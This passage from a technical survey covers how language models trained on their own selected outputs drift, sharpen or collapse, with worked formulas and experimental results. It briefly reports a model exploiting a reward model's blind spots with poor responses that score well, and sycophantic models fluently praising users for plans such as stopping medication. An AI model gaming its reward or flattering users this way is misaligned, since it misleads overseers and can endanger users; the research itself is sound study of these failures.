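| Dataset's own solutions | None | – | 37.3 | 38.7 |
| 8 attempts | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9 | 39.1 |
| Up to 64 extra attempts | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Up to 128 extra attempts | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Hint: final answer | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7 | 40.2 |
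| Hint: full solution | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1 | 41.1 |
| Hint: larger model's comments | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| Hint: opening steps | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6 | 41.3 |

Plain rejection sampling did no better than the dataset's own solutions on the first group of tests, and with Mistral 7B it did 3 points worse. Extra attempts without hints took up to five times the computation and added little more than a point. The best of the four hints was the opening steps of a solution, although it left more questions unsolved than the other three. Models that saw a full solution tended to skip steps in their own, so some of the extra correct solutions probably taught them less. All four hints bring in information from outside the model, so the gains don't show that a model can broaden its data unaided.

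Later researchers found the same tilt toward easy examples in models that take images as well as text. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025), the original data were balanced across five difficulty levels, but the easiest level made up 51.1% of the data that a model generated for itself, and the hardest had almost vanished.

Much of the newer work on hard problems uses reinforcement learning, which uses each attempt's score to adjust the model directly, making better attempts more likely and worse ones less likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from that problem. Encouraging more varied attempts does not seem to solve this, since *POPE* (2026) reports that, with a small Qwen model, about as many hard problems as before had no correct solution in eight tries.

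Hints raise the success rate more. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports that success on hard MATH problems rose from 9.1% to 79.0% when the prompt included a full solution prefix. The method in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds hints only when all attempts at a problem earn the same reward. A model that succeeds with a hint may not learn to solve the problem without one, so the system in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises hints that lead to solutions unlikely to help the model when the hint is removed.

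### Replacing the known answer with the model's belief

For many questions, nobody knows the correct answer, or finding it is too expensive. A developer can then reward an answer because the model is confident in it, or because the model gave it most often across several attempts.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving 12 five times and 15 three times. Majority voting treats 12 as correct, so the five solutions that reached it get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. A common form of reinforcement learning then subtracts the group's average reward, 0.625, which leaves +0.375 for each of the five and −0.625 for each of the three. The update makes the five solutions more probable and the other three less probable.

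This is still self-selection, even though no training set is stored. The model generates the candidates, sorts them by its own beliefs and trains on the result, repeating the process after every batch. Unlike in rejection sampling, a question with unanimous answers drops out, because subtracting the average leaves every reward at zero. Easy questions therefore take up less of the training. The greater danger is that the rewarded answer, 12, may be wrong.

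*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five rewards of this kind: majority voting and four measures of confidence. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The paper proves that majority voting leads to sharpening, in which the model's most common answer gradually displaces the alternatives. As long as the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1, at a rate that follows from the formula for repeated selection in the next section. The paper extends the argument to the confidence rewards. Sharpening makes a model more reliable if its first choice was right, but more confident in its mistake if that choice was wrong.

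They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training with known answers on three sets of competition problems. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. All five rewards eventually led to a decline, and nearly every change of settings changed only when it happened. With the most stable settings, the collapse came after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

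The kind of failure depended on how the reward measured confidence. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, which favours short texts, and the model's answers became too brief. Two other rewards favoured low average uncertainty per token, and one of these amounts to rewarding low perplexity. Under both, the model padded its answers with repetition, which is easy to predict. The model declined more slowly when the reward was based on majority voting or a measure called self-certainty.

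He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using the reward for low perplexity, to see whether the early gains came from corrected mistakes. On 22 problems, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

They attribute the timing of the collapse to how well a model's confidence tracks correctness at the start. Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 updates before the accuracy of their rewards fell below 1%. Those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with known answers. This fits the explanation, but differences in general ability could account for both results. Batch size and the number of attempts per question also changed the timing, so the abstract's claim that the model's starting point determines it "rather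 than engineering choices" is too strong.

Training remained stable for 600 updates on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. In one test, training on 32 problems improved the model's scores on other problems, even though its majority answer was wrong from the start on nearly all 32. He et al. suggest that the model memorises a few isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. By their measure, output probabilities shifted about half as much in the model trained on 32 problems as in the one trained on 512.

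These results are odd because more data usually makes training safer and wrong answers usually make it worse. Two papers from October 2026 offer explanations.

### Why more problems can cause collapse

A fully collapsed model gives the same answer to everything. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes how Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained by majority voting, came to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1.

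Sharpening each problem separately can't produce this, because different problems start with different majority answers. Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces it to the parameters that all problems share. In the simplest version of the theory, every problem has two possible answers, and the model's leaning towards one of them has two parts:

leaning on problem i = uᵢ + λv

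Each problem i has its own number uᵢ, and all the problems share a number v, which could represent a general tilt towards answering "1". The parameter λ is how strongly v affects each problem.

Training strengthens uᵢ only when a batch includes problem i, so with N problems each uᵢ gets 1/N of the training. Every batch can change v. If there are few problems, each one settles on its own answer before v has grown much. If there are many, they stay undecided for longer, and a small chance tilt in v has time to grow until it overrides them. The number of problems at which this starts to happen is roughly:

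critical number = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the chance tilt, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In simulations with three votes per problem, λ = 0.1 and fairly uncertain starting answers, the critical number was about 536 problems. Problems on which the model already gives one answer more than 79% of the time dampen the shared tilt.

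Ding then trained a small neural network to say which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum, again rewarding it for agreeing with its own votes. No run collapsed when the network was built so that it could not shift all its answers in the same direction. When Ding added a strong shift of this kind, nearly every run collapsed again. This is good evidence that such a shift caused the collapse in that network, but measurements taken before training could not reliably predict which runs would collapse, and Ding did not test a pre-trained language model.

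Ding also tried rewarding the network for using both answers equally often. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned another arbitrary rule that produced balanced answers. A developer who checks only that a model's answers are balanced could miss this collapse.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the other oddity by looking at whole batches. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in how the model later answered it, and the rest came from the other questions. If wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out. The updates from correct answers have more in common, so they add up.

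They measured this in five models. After they corrected for the noise from using a limited number of questions, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from known answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but they estimated that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

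They also reversed some of the correct labels, either at random or by a rule based on the length of the response. In the table, 1 means that the expected update points in the same direction as with correct labels, and a negative number means that it points away. (The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.)

| Labels reversed | At random | By response length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
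| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The number of errors matters much less here than whether they have something in common. This makes biases hard to correct, because they are systematic. A scorer that overrates long answers makes a similar mistake on every question, and larger batches will not average it out. The effect can be small, though. An ordinary reward model scored 0.98 on the same scale, and one confidence reward scored 0.97 after a correction for length.

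Nearly identical updates led to models of different quality. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates and tested it on 500 problems from MATH. The majority answer was right on 74.7% of them before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on known answers. The errors from successive updates also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The run may have been too short to reach a collapse like the one He and colleagues observed.

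An external checker can also make the same error on many problems. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when the wrong answer was different for every problem. When the wrong answer was the same for all 64, the share after training averaged 16%, although the ten runs varied widely. At a higher learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average with the same wrong answer, but still fell with different ones. The checker accepted the same number of wrong answers in both cases, so its error rate alone would not have predicted the difference.

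### When the model's belief is good enough

A majority vote can fail because the model made too few attempts or because the answer it is most likely to give is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that more attempts help only in the first case. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. Going from 9 attempts to 99 raises the vote's accuracy from 73% to about 98%. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same increase lowers the vote's accuracy from 27% to about 2%.

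A nearly unanimous vote can therefore be wrong, and a developer who buys human labels only for questions with split votes will miss these mistakes. They also make up many of the errors in training. In one run that *TRUER* (2026) describes, rewards for wrong answers accounted for 82% of all reward errors in the last stage.

The right answer is often among the attempts even when the majority answer is wrong. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) tried to preserve such answers by adding a bonus for rare ones. They used 128 problems from MATH, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For the last column, a separate model trained to score reasoning picked one of the 32 attempts.

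| Training | Single attempt | At least one of 32 attempts | Attempt picked by a separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | – | 60.3 |
| Majority vote | 48.1 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| Majority vote with a bonus for rare answers | 36.5 | 71.0 | 56.9 |

The bonus kept more correct answers available but lost most of the improvement in single attempts. Hwang and Hwang also proved, for a simplified model, that a bonus treating all answers alike cannot change which answer is most common. Something else has to pick out the right answer, and here the separate model did best when choosing among the untrained model's attempts. A developer who expects to have a good external check later may be better off not training on votes first.

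A model's judgement is more useful when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In experiments by He and colleagues, small Qwen models combined given numbers into an expression that reaches a target, then judged whether their own expressions were correct. Training on these judgements worked much better than rewarding confidence. The judgements became less accurate at first, as the model found wrong expressions that it judged correct, but they later recovered and the model kept improving. The accuracy of the version already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

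Training on votes therefore looks reasonable for a model that usually gets the right answer and makes scattered arithmetic slips, at least for a short run or a small set of problems. It is a poor choice for a model that always reads "at least five" as "more than five", because most of its attempts will repeat that mistake. The experiments covered mathematics and similar tasks, so applying their results to opinions or style is an inference, but the risk is probably greater there. Like GRAPE, a majority vote would favour whichever opinion the model already leans towards, and there would be no answer key to check for this bias.

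## Calculating what repeated selection does to a bias

A scorer's small preference can have a large effect over many rounds of selection and training, because each round starts with the bias left by the last. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when a model keeps training on selected samples of its own output. They were thinking of image generators such as Midjourney, whose users pick one of four pictures and whose chosen pictures end up in training sets, but the same mathematics applies to a language model's answers.

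### The selection formula

In each round, the current model produces K candidates. A selector picks one of them, with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's score. The next model trains on a large number of these picks.

Let p(x) be the probability that the current model produces the output x. Among K candidates, x turns up K × p(x) times on average. Its chance of winning each time is exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K candidates. When K is large, that sum is close to K times the average of exp(r), so K cancels out:

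new p(x) = old p(x) × exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) over the old model's outputs)

This assumes many candidates per choice, a score that never changes, and a new model that fits the selected data exactly. If the outputs fall into two types, A and B, the average cancels out too:

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp(score of A − score of B)

Every round multiplies the odds of A to B by the same factor. Suppose 60% of a model's answers use headings (type A), 40% are plain prose (type B), and the scorer favours A by 1.2 to 1. The odds start at 60/40, or 1.5, and one round raises them to 1.8 (a 64% share for A). After five rounds they are 1.5 × 1.2⁵ = 3.73 (79%), and after ten they are 9.29 (90%). These numbers are illustrative, but a preference of this size is plausible, since Awuni and colleagues found a larger one for answers from the judge's own model family.

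Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that the variance shrinks towards zero. Selection therefore changes the model quickly when its outputs' scores vary widely, and stops only when all the remaining outputs have the same score. These outputs keep their original relative proportions. If the scorer responds only to headings, the model ends up always using headings, but its vocabulary can still vary if it is unrelated to the use of headings.

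A score often correlates with things it was not meant to measure. Ferbach and colleagues showed this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. In each round the generator made 50,000 images and they kept 2,500, favouring those on which an image classifier was most confident, regardless of class. The shares of the ten classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident on some classes than on others. Selecting text by a language model's confidence could similarly skew the shares of topics or dialects.

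The formula also connects repeated selection to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score highly but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. With many candidates, t rounds of selection give the same result as one RLHF run with a penalty of strength 1/t. Sharpening under majority voting roughly follows the same formula, with the odds of the majority answer growing by a constant factor each round.

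Real selection can change type A's share more slowly or much faster than the formula predicts. With only two candidates per choice, both are often the same type, so the scorer's choice can't favor either type. Type A then reaches 70% after five rounds instead of 79%, and 79% after ten instead of 90%. But if the developer always keeps the highest-scoring of four answers, and A always scores a little higher than B, a B answer is kept only when all four candidates are B. This happens 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴), so A rises from 60% to 97% in a single round.

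Fine-tuning also seldom reproduces its data exactly. If training is short and the model moves only halfway towards the selected mix, the drift is slower but has the same end point. A model may carry a habit over to prompts outside its training set. The formula ignores this effect because it treats every output as a separate item.

### Adding reference data

Reference data can stop the drift before one type takes over. If a fraction α of each round's data is reference data, the update becomes:

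new share of A = α × (share of A in the reference data) + (1 − α) × (share of A after selection)

The table continues the example, using reference data with the original 60/40 mix.

| Round | Selection only | One-tenth reference data | Half reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| 5 | 79% | 74% | 64% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| 20 | 98% | 82% | 64% |
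| Long run | 100% | 82% | 64% |

The share settles where the reference data removes as much of the bias as selection adds. When one-tenth of the data is reference data, the share settles at 82.4%, where selection alone would add 2.5 points per round. The total drift is nine times that, or 22.4 points, because each round has nine parts of selected data to one part of reference data.

Reference data also limits the harm from a strong preference. Even if the scorer always picked A, B would stay at 20% of the output if half the training data were reference data, and at 4% if a tenth were. In Ferbach and colleagues' experiment with classifier confidence, the ten classes stayed roughly even when two-thirds of the data were real images, and the average score still rose.

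The reference data doesn't need to match the original mix. To hold A at exactly 60%, the developer could use half reference data with 56% A, or a tenth with 21% A. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with a scorer that initially favoured aeroplanes. They wanted each of four other classes to keep at least 8% of the output. With half reference data, spread evenly over the ten classes, these four fell to between 5.9% and 7.7% after 20 rounds. With only a third reference data, weighted towards the four classes, all of them stayed above 8%. The assumed cost of collecting the data was about 7% higher, because examples of those classes cost more.

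Ferbach and colleagues did not prove that training with reference data always converges. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved that it does with an unlimited number of candidates and any amount of reference data, provided the reference data includes some top-scoring outputs. With K candidates, their proof requires reference data to make up more than (K − 1)/K of each round, which is over half for two candidates and over three-quarters for four. Whether training converges below that level is an open question.

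They also showed that selection without reference data is unstable, because a tiny change to the score can completely change the end state. If the scorer favours either A or B by 1.001 to 1, the favoured one eventually takes over. This matters little to a developer who runs five rounds, since a preference that small would take about 1,800 rounds to raise A from 60% to 90%.

### Bounded growth without a scorer

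A bias can grow even when nobody scores the outputs. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models whose outputs join the training data for later models, as happens when people post a model's photo tags online. Each round adds m examples that people labelled and k that the current model labelled, and all the earlier data stays in. If training never makes a model more than δ more biased than its data, the bias can never exceed its original level by more than:

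(m + k)/m × δ

The limit is 5δ if the model labels 80% of the new examples and 2δ if it labels half. If humans label none of them, there is no limit.

The size of δ depends largely on how the model picks its outputs, because always taking the most probable output is itself a kind of selection. Suppose photographs of women in hospitals give no clue about who is a doctor and who is a nurse, and two-thirds of the labels say "nurse". A model that always gives the most probable label will call every woman a nurse, while one that samples labels according to their probabilities will call about two-thirds of them nurses.

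Taori and Hashimoto compared the limit with three experiments. In the first, half of the images were dogs, and δ was small. The share of images the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half.

The second used pictures of activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. With δ at 20 points, the limit of 5δ is useless because it allows a share above 100%. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half. For activities with a male majority, the predictions shifted towards "male".

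In the third experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences and learned from its own completions for 13 rounds. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks, which were common in its repetitive text. The average per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable text. The beam search increase exceeded the predicted limit. They had estimated δ from the first model alone, and a model using beam search is not guaranteed to keep to that δ as its data changes.

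The limit also assumes a continuing supply of new human examples with the original mix, which many fine-tuning projects lack. A developer who also filters the model's outputs would need to include the filter's bias in δ.

### Convergence to the verifier's view

Some filters keep only the examples that look correct. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call such a filter a verifier in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, and their analysis allows for its mistakes. Their theory covers linear regression, which in its simplest form means estimating the slope of a line from noisy points.

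1. Fit a line to a small set of real points.
2. Use the fitted line to generate new points, with random noise.
3. Have the verifier reject any point that lies too far from its own estimate of the line.
4. Fit a new line to the accepted points, and return to step 2.

The first round can bring the line closer to the truth. When a line is fitted to only a few points, its slope depends heavily on chance, and the verifier removes generated points that reflect chance errors in the original sample. This reduces the variance of the estimate but adds bias if the verifier's own estimate is off. The total error falls if the verifier is accurate enough and accepts enough points.

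Over many rounds, the model's estimate converges to the verifier's. Yi and colleagues proved that the expected squared distance between the two shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from noise that fades as the samples grow. A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence but doesn't change the end point.

Suppose the true slope is 2, the verifier's estimate is 2.5, the model's estimate starts at 1, and each round halves the gap between the two estimates. Over four rounds, the model's estimate rises to 1.75, 2.13, 2.31 and 2.41. Its error drops from 1 to 0.13 in the first two rounds, then climbs towards 0.5. A developer who tested only the first two rounds would see steady improvement.

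Yi and colleagues ran a regression simulation for 60 rounds with a biased verifier, and the model did end up at the verifier's values instead of the true ones. They then trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In each round, a verifier kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that looked most real. They selected within each digit so that easily drawn digits wouldn't dominate the selected images.

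After 40 rounds with a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better. A generator trained directly on those images scored 17.6. Weaker verifiers stopped helping early or made the images worse, and with no verifier the images degraded badly.

The third test used SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news articles. The researchers kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its scores rose over the early rounds and then levelled off, while training without the filter brought no clear improvement. But the human summaries were an external check, so this test can't show whether a language model would take on a verifier's mistakes. Only the regression simulation tested that directly, and it had a single correct answer to measure against, which open-ended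 writing may not have.

### When the model is its own verifier

Yi and colleagues assume that the verifier brings in outside information, so applying their result to a model that verifies itself is an inference. If the verifier is a frozen copy of the starting model, its standard is the one the model already has. Repeated training should then make the answers less scattered without changing the systematic errors. If each new model becomes the verifier, there is no fixed standard to converge on, and a chance mistake in one round can become part of the standard for the next.

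*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes such loops as removing the errors that the verifier can detect and keeping those it can't. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, 15% contain errors that the verifier always catches, and 5% contain errors that it never catches. Filtering raises the accuracy to 94%, since 80 right answers remain for every 5 wrong ones. More rounds leave the accuracy at 94%, because the verifier accepts all the remaining answers, including the wrong ones.

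The problem is worse if the verifier shares the mistaken belief behind those errors and so slightly prefers the wrong answers. Under the selection formula, a preference of 1.2 to 1 raises the share of wrong answers from 6% to 28% in ten rounds. This is a realistic worry, because the judges in Mahbub and Feng's study tended to pick the answer they agreed with.

The scorer may also learn from the model's output. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses RLHF in which developers retrain the reward model on responses from the language model it scores. The language model exploits the reward model's blind spots by producing poor responses that score well, and feedback on those responses reinforces the blind spots.

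Wei and colleagues offer the closest formal description of a model that judges itself. In their theory, the scorer's preferences move a little in each round towards the average of what the model now produces. They intended this to describe people whose tastes adapt to AI-generated content, but it should also roughly fit a judge retrained along with the model. Without reference data, the process has no single end state, and any kind of output can become dominant if it starts with a large enough advantage, after which the model and the scorer reinforce each other.

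They also tested this on CIFAR-10. When the scorer initially preferred aeroplanes, their share of the images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When it initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed roughly even in both cases. The 90% figure comes from the experiment, not the theory. With preferences this strong, the proof of a single end state applies only if selected data makes up less than a billionth of each round.

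A model can still usefully verify its own work if it has information it lacked when writing. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a method that trains a verifier to imitate a better-informed version of itself, then uses its feedback to train the model that writes the answers. That model's single-attempt success rate, measured without the verifier, rose about 30% (in relative terms) above the level at which ordinary reinforcement learning had stalled.

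### Alternating between preferences

A developer can also use scorers that rate different outputs highest. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied a loop that picks one of two scorers at random for each selection, the first with probability q. If each scorer's top-rated outputs get low scores from the other, and outputs that neither rates highly die out, the model settles on a mixture of the two scorers' top-rated outputs, in shares close to q and 1 − q, even without reference data.

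The result depends on the preferences being strong. To apply their formula to the two types of answer, suppose that the first scorer favours A by g to 1 and the second favours B by the same amount. The share of A then settles at:

(q(g + 1) − 1)/(g − 1)

If this value is above 1, A takes over completely, and if it is below 0, B does. When the developer uses the first scorer 60% of the time, A settles at 62% if g is 10 and at 70% if g is 3, but takes over if g is 1.2. Weak preferences largely average out, leaving a slight advantage for the type favoured by the scorer used more often. When g is 1.2, both types survive only if q is between about 45% and 55%. Alternating between two mildly biased scorers is therefore poor protection unless the developer balances them carefully.

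The experiments also suggest that balance between the scorers matters, perhaps more than the theory implies. Falahati and colleagues used scorers that each favoured one CIFAR-10 class and measured the entropy of the class shares, which is 0 for a single class and 2.30 for ten equal ones. The entropy was 1.10 with q at 50% but only 0.04 with q at 30%. A 30/70 mixture of two classes would have an entropy of 0.61, so the less favoured class must have almost disappeared. Five equally weighted scorers raised the entropy to 1.69 and gave better images. In a test with GPT-2, two scorers favoured different response lengths, and the response lengths stayed more varied when the two targets were further apart.

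Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied a related case in which a fraction of the selections follow a different score from the one the developer cares about. They had malicious users in mind, but a biased judge on a panel would have a similar effect. If the outputs that do well on one score also tend to do well on the other, the intended score keeps rising. If they tend to do badly on the other, the intended score may fall, and adding real data does not always prevent this.

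These calculations each follow one model, although developers often train on text from several. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), two models learn from each other's outputs as well as their own. Selecting more of one model's data to match its users' preferences can then leave that model further from those preferences, because the selection also changes the other model, whose outputs the first model trains on.

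## What repeated training rounds did to biases in experiments

The selection formula predicts that whatever a scorer favours will keep growing. In experiments with language models, biases have sometimes grown, sometimes held steady and sometimes faded. Some of these experiments have a model judge its own answers, while others train it on everything it writes, so they don't all test the same thing.

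### A model that rewards its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B judge its own training data over several rounds. Before the first round, they fine-tuned it on 3,200 examples written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer.

1. Take new prompts written by a separate, fixed model.
2. Have the current model write four answers to each prompt.
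3. Have the same model grade each answer out of 5, three times, and average the grades.
4. Pair the best answer with the worst, drop ties, and train the current model on the pairs.

The researchers trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. They ran two DPO rounds, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs, and started each from the weights (the numbers inside the model) that the previous round had produced.

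| Measure | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

The answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues note that this may have raised the win rate. They also preferred the later models in their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts, though people can favour long answers too. Scores on mathematics and factual questions fell slightly. The researchers concluded that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had and added little new knowledge.

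The model's grades came to agree slightly more with human rankings. This is only weak evidence that its judgement was not becoming more biased, because the rankings covered answers written by people, not the model's own increasingly long ones. The experiment also had no comparison run with a judge that ignored length. Some of the growth in length could have come from the training method, or from answers that were longer because they were better.

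Imitating the top-rated answers did not have the same effect. Adding 11,254 self-written answers with perfect grades to ordinary supervised training produced a model that won 29% of comparisons with the original and lost 30%. The model apparently needed the contrast between good and bad answers to change much.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler loop, in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model gives it. If we put this reward into the selection formula, each round squares the odds between two answers. A model that starts by giving one answer 60% of the time and the other 40% would give the first 69%, 84% and 96% of the time after one, two and three rounds. With a fixed preference of 1.2 to 1 for the first answer, it would reach only 72% after three rounds. A judge that favours familiar text could have a somewhat similar effect, because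 its preference would strengthen as the favoured text became more familiar.

Later methods changed the training loop to address such problems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgments and the training explicitly limits the bias towards long answers.

### Overrating without retraining

A model's judgement of its own work can become less accurate even when its weights stay the same. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied self-refinement, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. The model keeps a revision only if it scores the revision higher than the previous version.

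In the main human check, a graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before refinement and after ten steps, on a scale from −25 to 0. Self-bias, defined as the model's score minus the human score, rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The translations became more fluent according to an automatic measure, but the human scores did not improve.

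Xu and colleagues also tested one selection step from the self-rewarding method. They had three open models write up to 32 translations of each sentence and pick the best. Llama 2 7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points on average, and the one it picked from 32 by 20.9 points. The gap also grew for the other two models, though for one it dipped before rising. This was a single round of selection, and the researchers did not train the models on the chosen translations.

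Part of this growth would occur even if the judge had no systematic bias. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The judge will then overrate the highest-scoring of 4 candidates by about 5 points on average, and the highest-scoring of 32 by about 10. Self-refinement has the same problem, because a revision is kept only when its score goes up. The results therefore show that selection accumulates a judge's errors, but not that the judge's preference for its own text becomes stronger.

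Self-bias was lower and the translations did improve when the feedback came from a separate model that could see a correct translation.

### Training on everything the model writes

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows when models learn from their predecessors' outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They used seven traits:

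- a mystical, effusive tone, which they call "bliss"
- superstitious optimism, or "lucky"
- hopelessness
- misanthropy
- sycophancy
- pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA
- misalignment, which they introduced with examples of risky financial advice

Researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a few examples of one trait to make a seed model. The seed model then wrote new text, the next model was trained on that text, and the process repeated. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions for the trait and for coherence, both on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any round from the fourth onwards. This threshold excludes most random variation, but it also excludes slow growth, such as a rise from 60 to 70.

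In the supervised runs, the researchers did not filter or rank the outputs, so these runs test self-training without selection and do not show what effect a biased scorer would have had. Most of the runs also restarted from the initial model in every round, so the trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text.

The traits mostly held steady or faded. With 250 or 1,000 outputs per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, in some runs for 20 rounds. Traits grew mainly in runs with very little data, and small changes could reverse the growth. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 outputs per round, but with 26 seed examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round.

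Roe and colleagues also had models write free-form documents instead of answers to users. They tested three of the traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism, and two for misalignment.

Amplified models usually became less coherent. One lucky model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis, and hopeless models repeated the same apology. The researchers consider this a natural safeguard, because a broken model is easy to notice. This safeguard is less reassuring for sycophancy, because some sycophantic models still wrote fluently while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

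To see how repeatable the growth was, the researchers reran settings that had already produced it. With the same seed model but new random choices, 43 of 170 supervised runs amplified the trait, including 20 of 30 for hopelessness and none of 20 for lucky. When they also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 did. The true rate is probably higher, because some of the retrained seed models never acquired the trait.

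### Preferring the newest answers

The results changed when Roe and colleagues used preference pairs. After the seed round, they took each chosen answer from the previous round's model and each rejected answer from the initial model. They thus selected answers by a fixed rule, always choosing the newer model's answer regardless of its content. They intended this to represent users who consistently prefer newer models.

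The experiments used a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 40 to 160 pairs per round. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, the bliss and lucky biases grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly grew. Growth occurred across a wide range of settings. The early models scored close to the initial model, so a check after the first round could have missed the problem. Coherence scores usually stayed high, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth round.

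When each round restarted from the initial weights, most of the growth disappeared. The exception was training on a large set of pairs with a constant learning rate, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second round.

Restarting from the original weights each round can limit how much a bias builds up. Suppose a model mentions luck in 10% of its answers, and one round of preference training multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the weights carry over, the share reaches 56% after six rounds. If every round starts again from 10% with the same multiplier, the share is 14% each time. The multiplier could grow as the chosen answers become more extreme, but a short training run limits how far the model can move.

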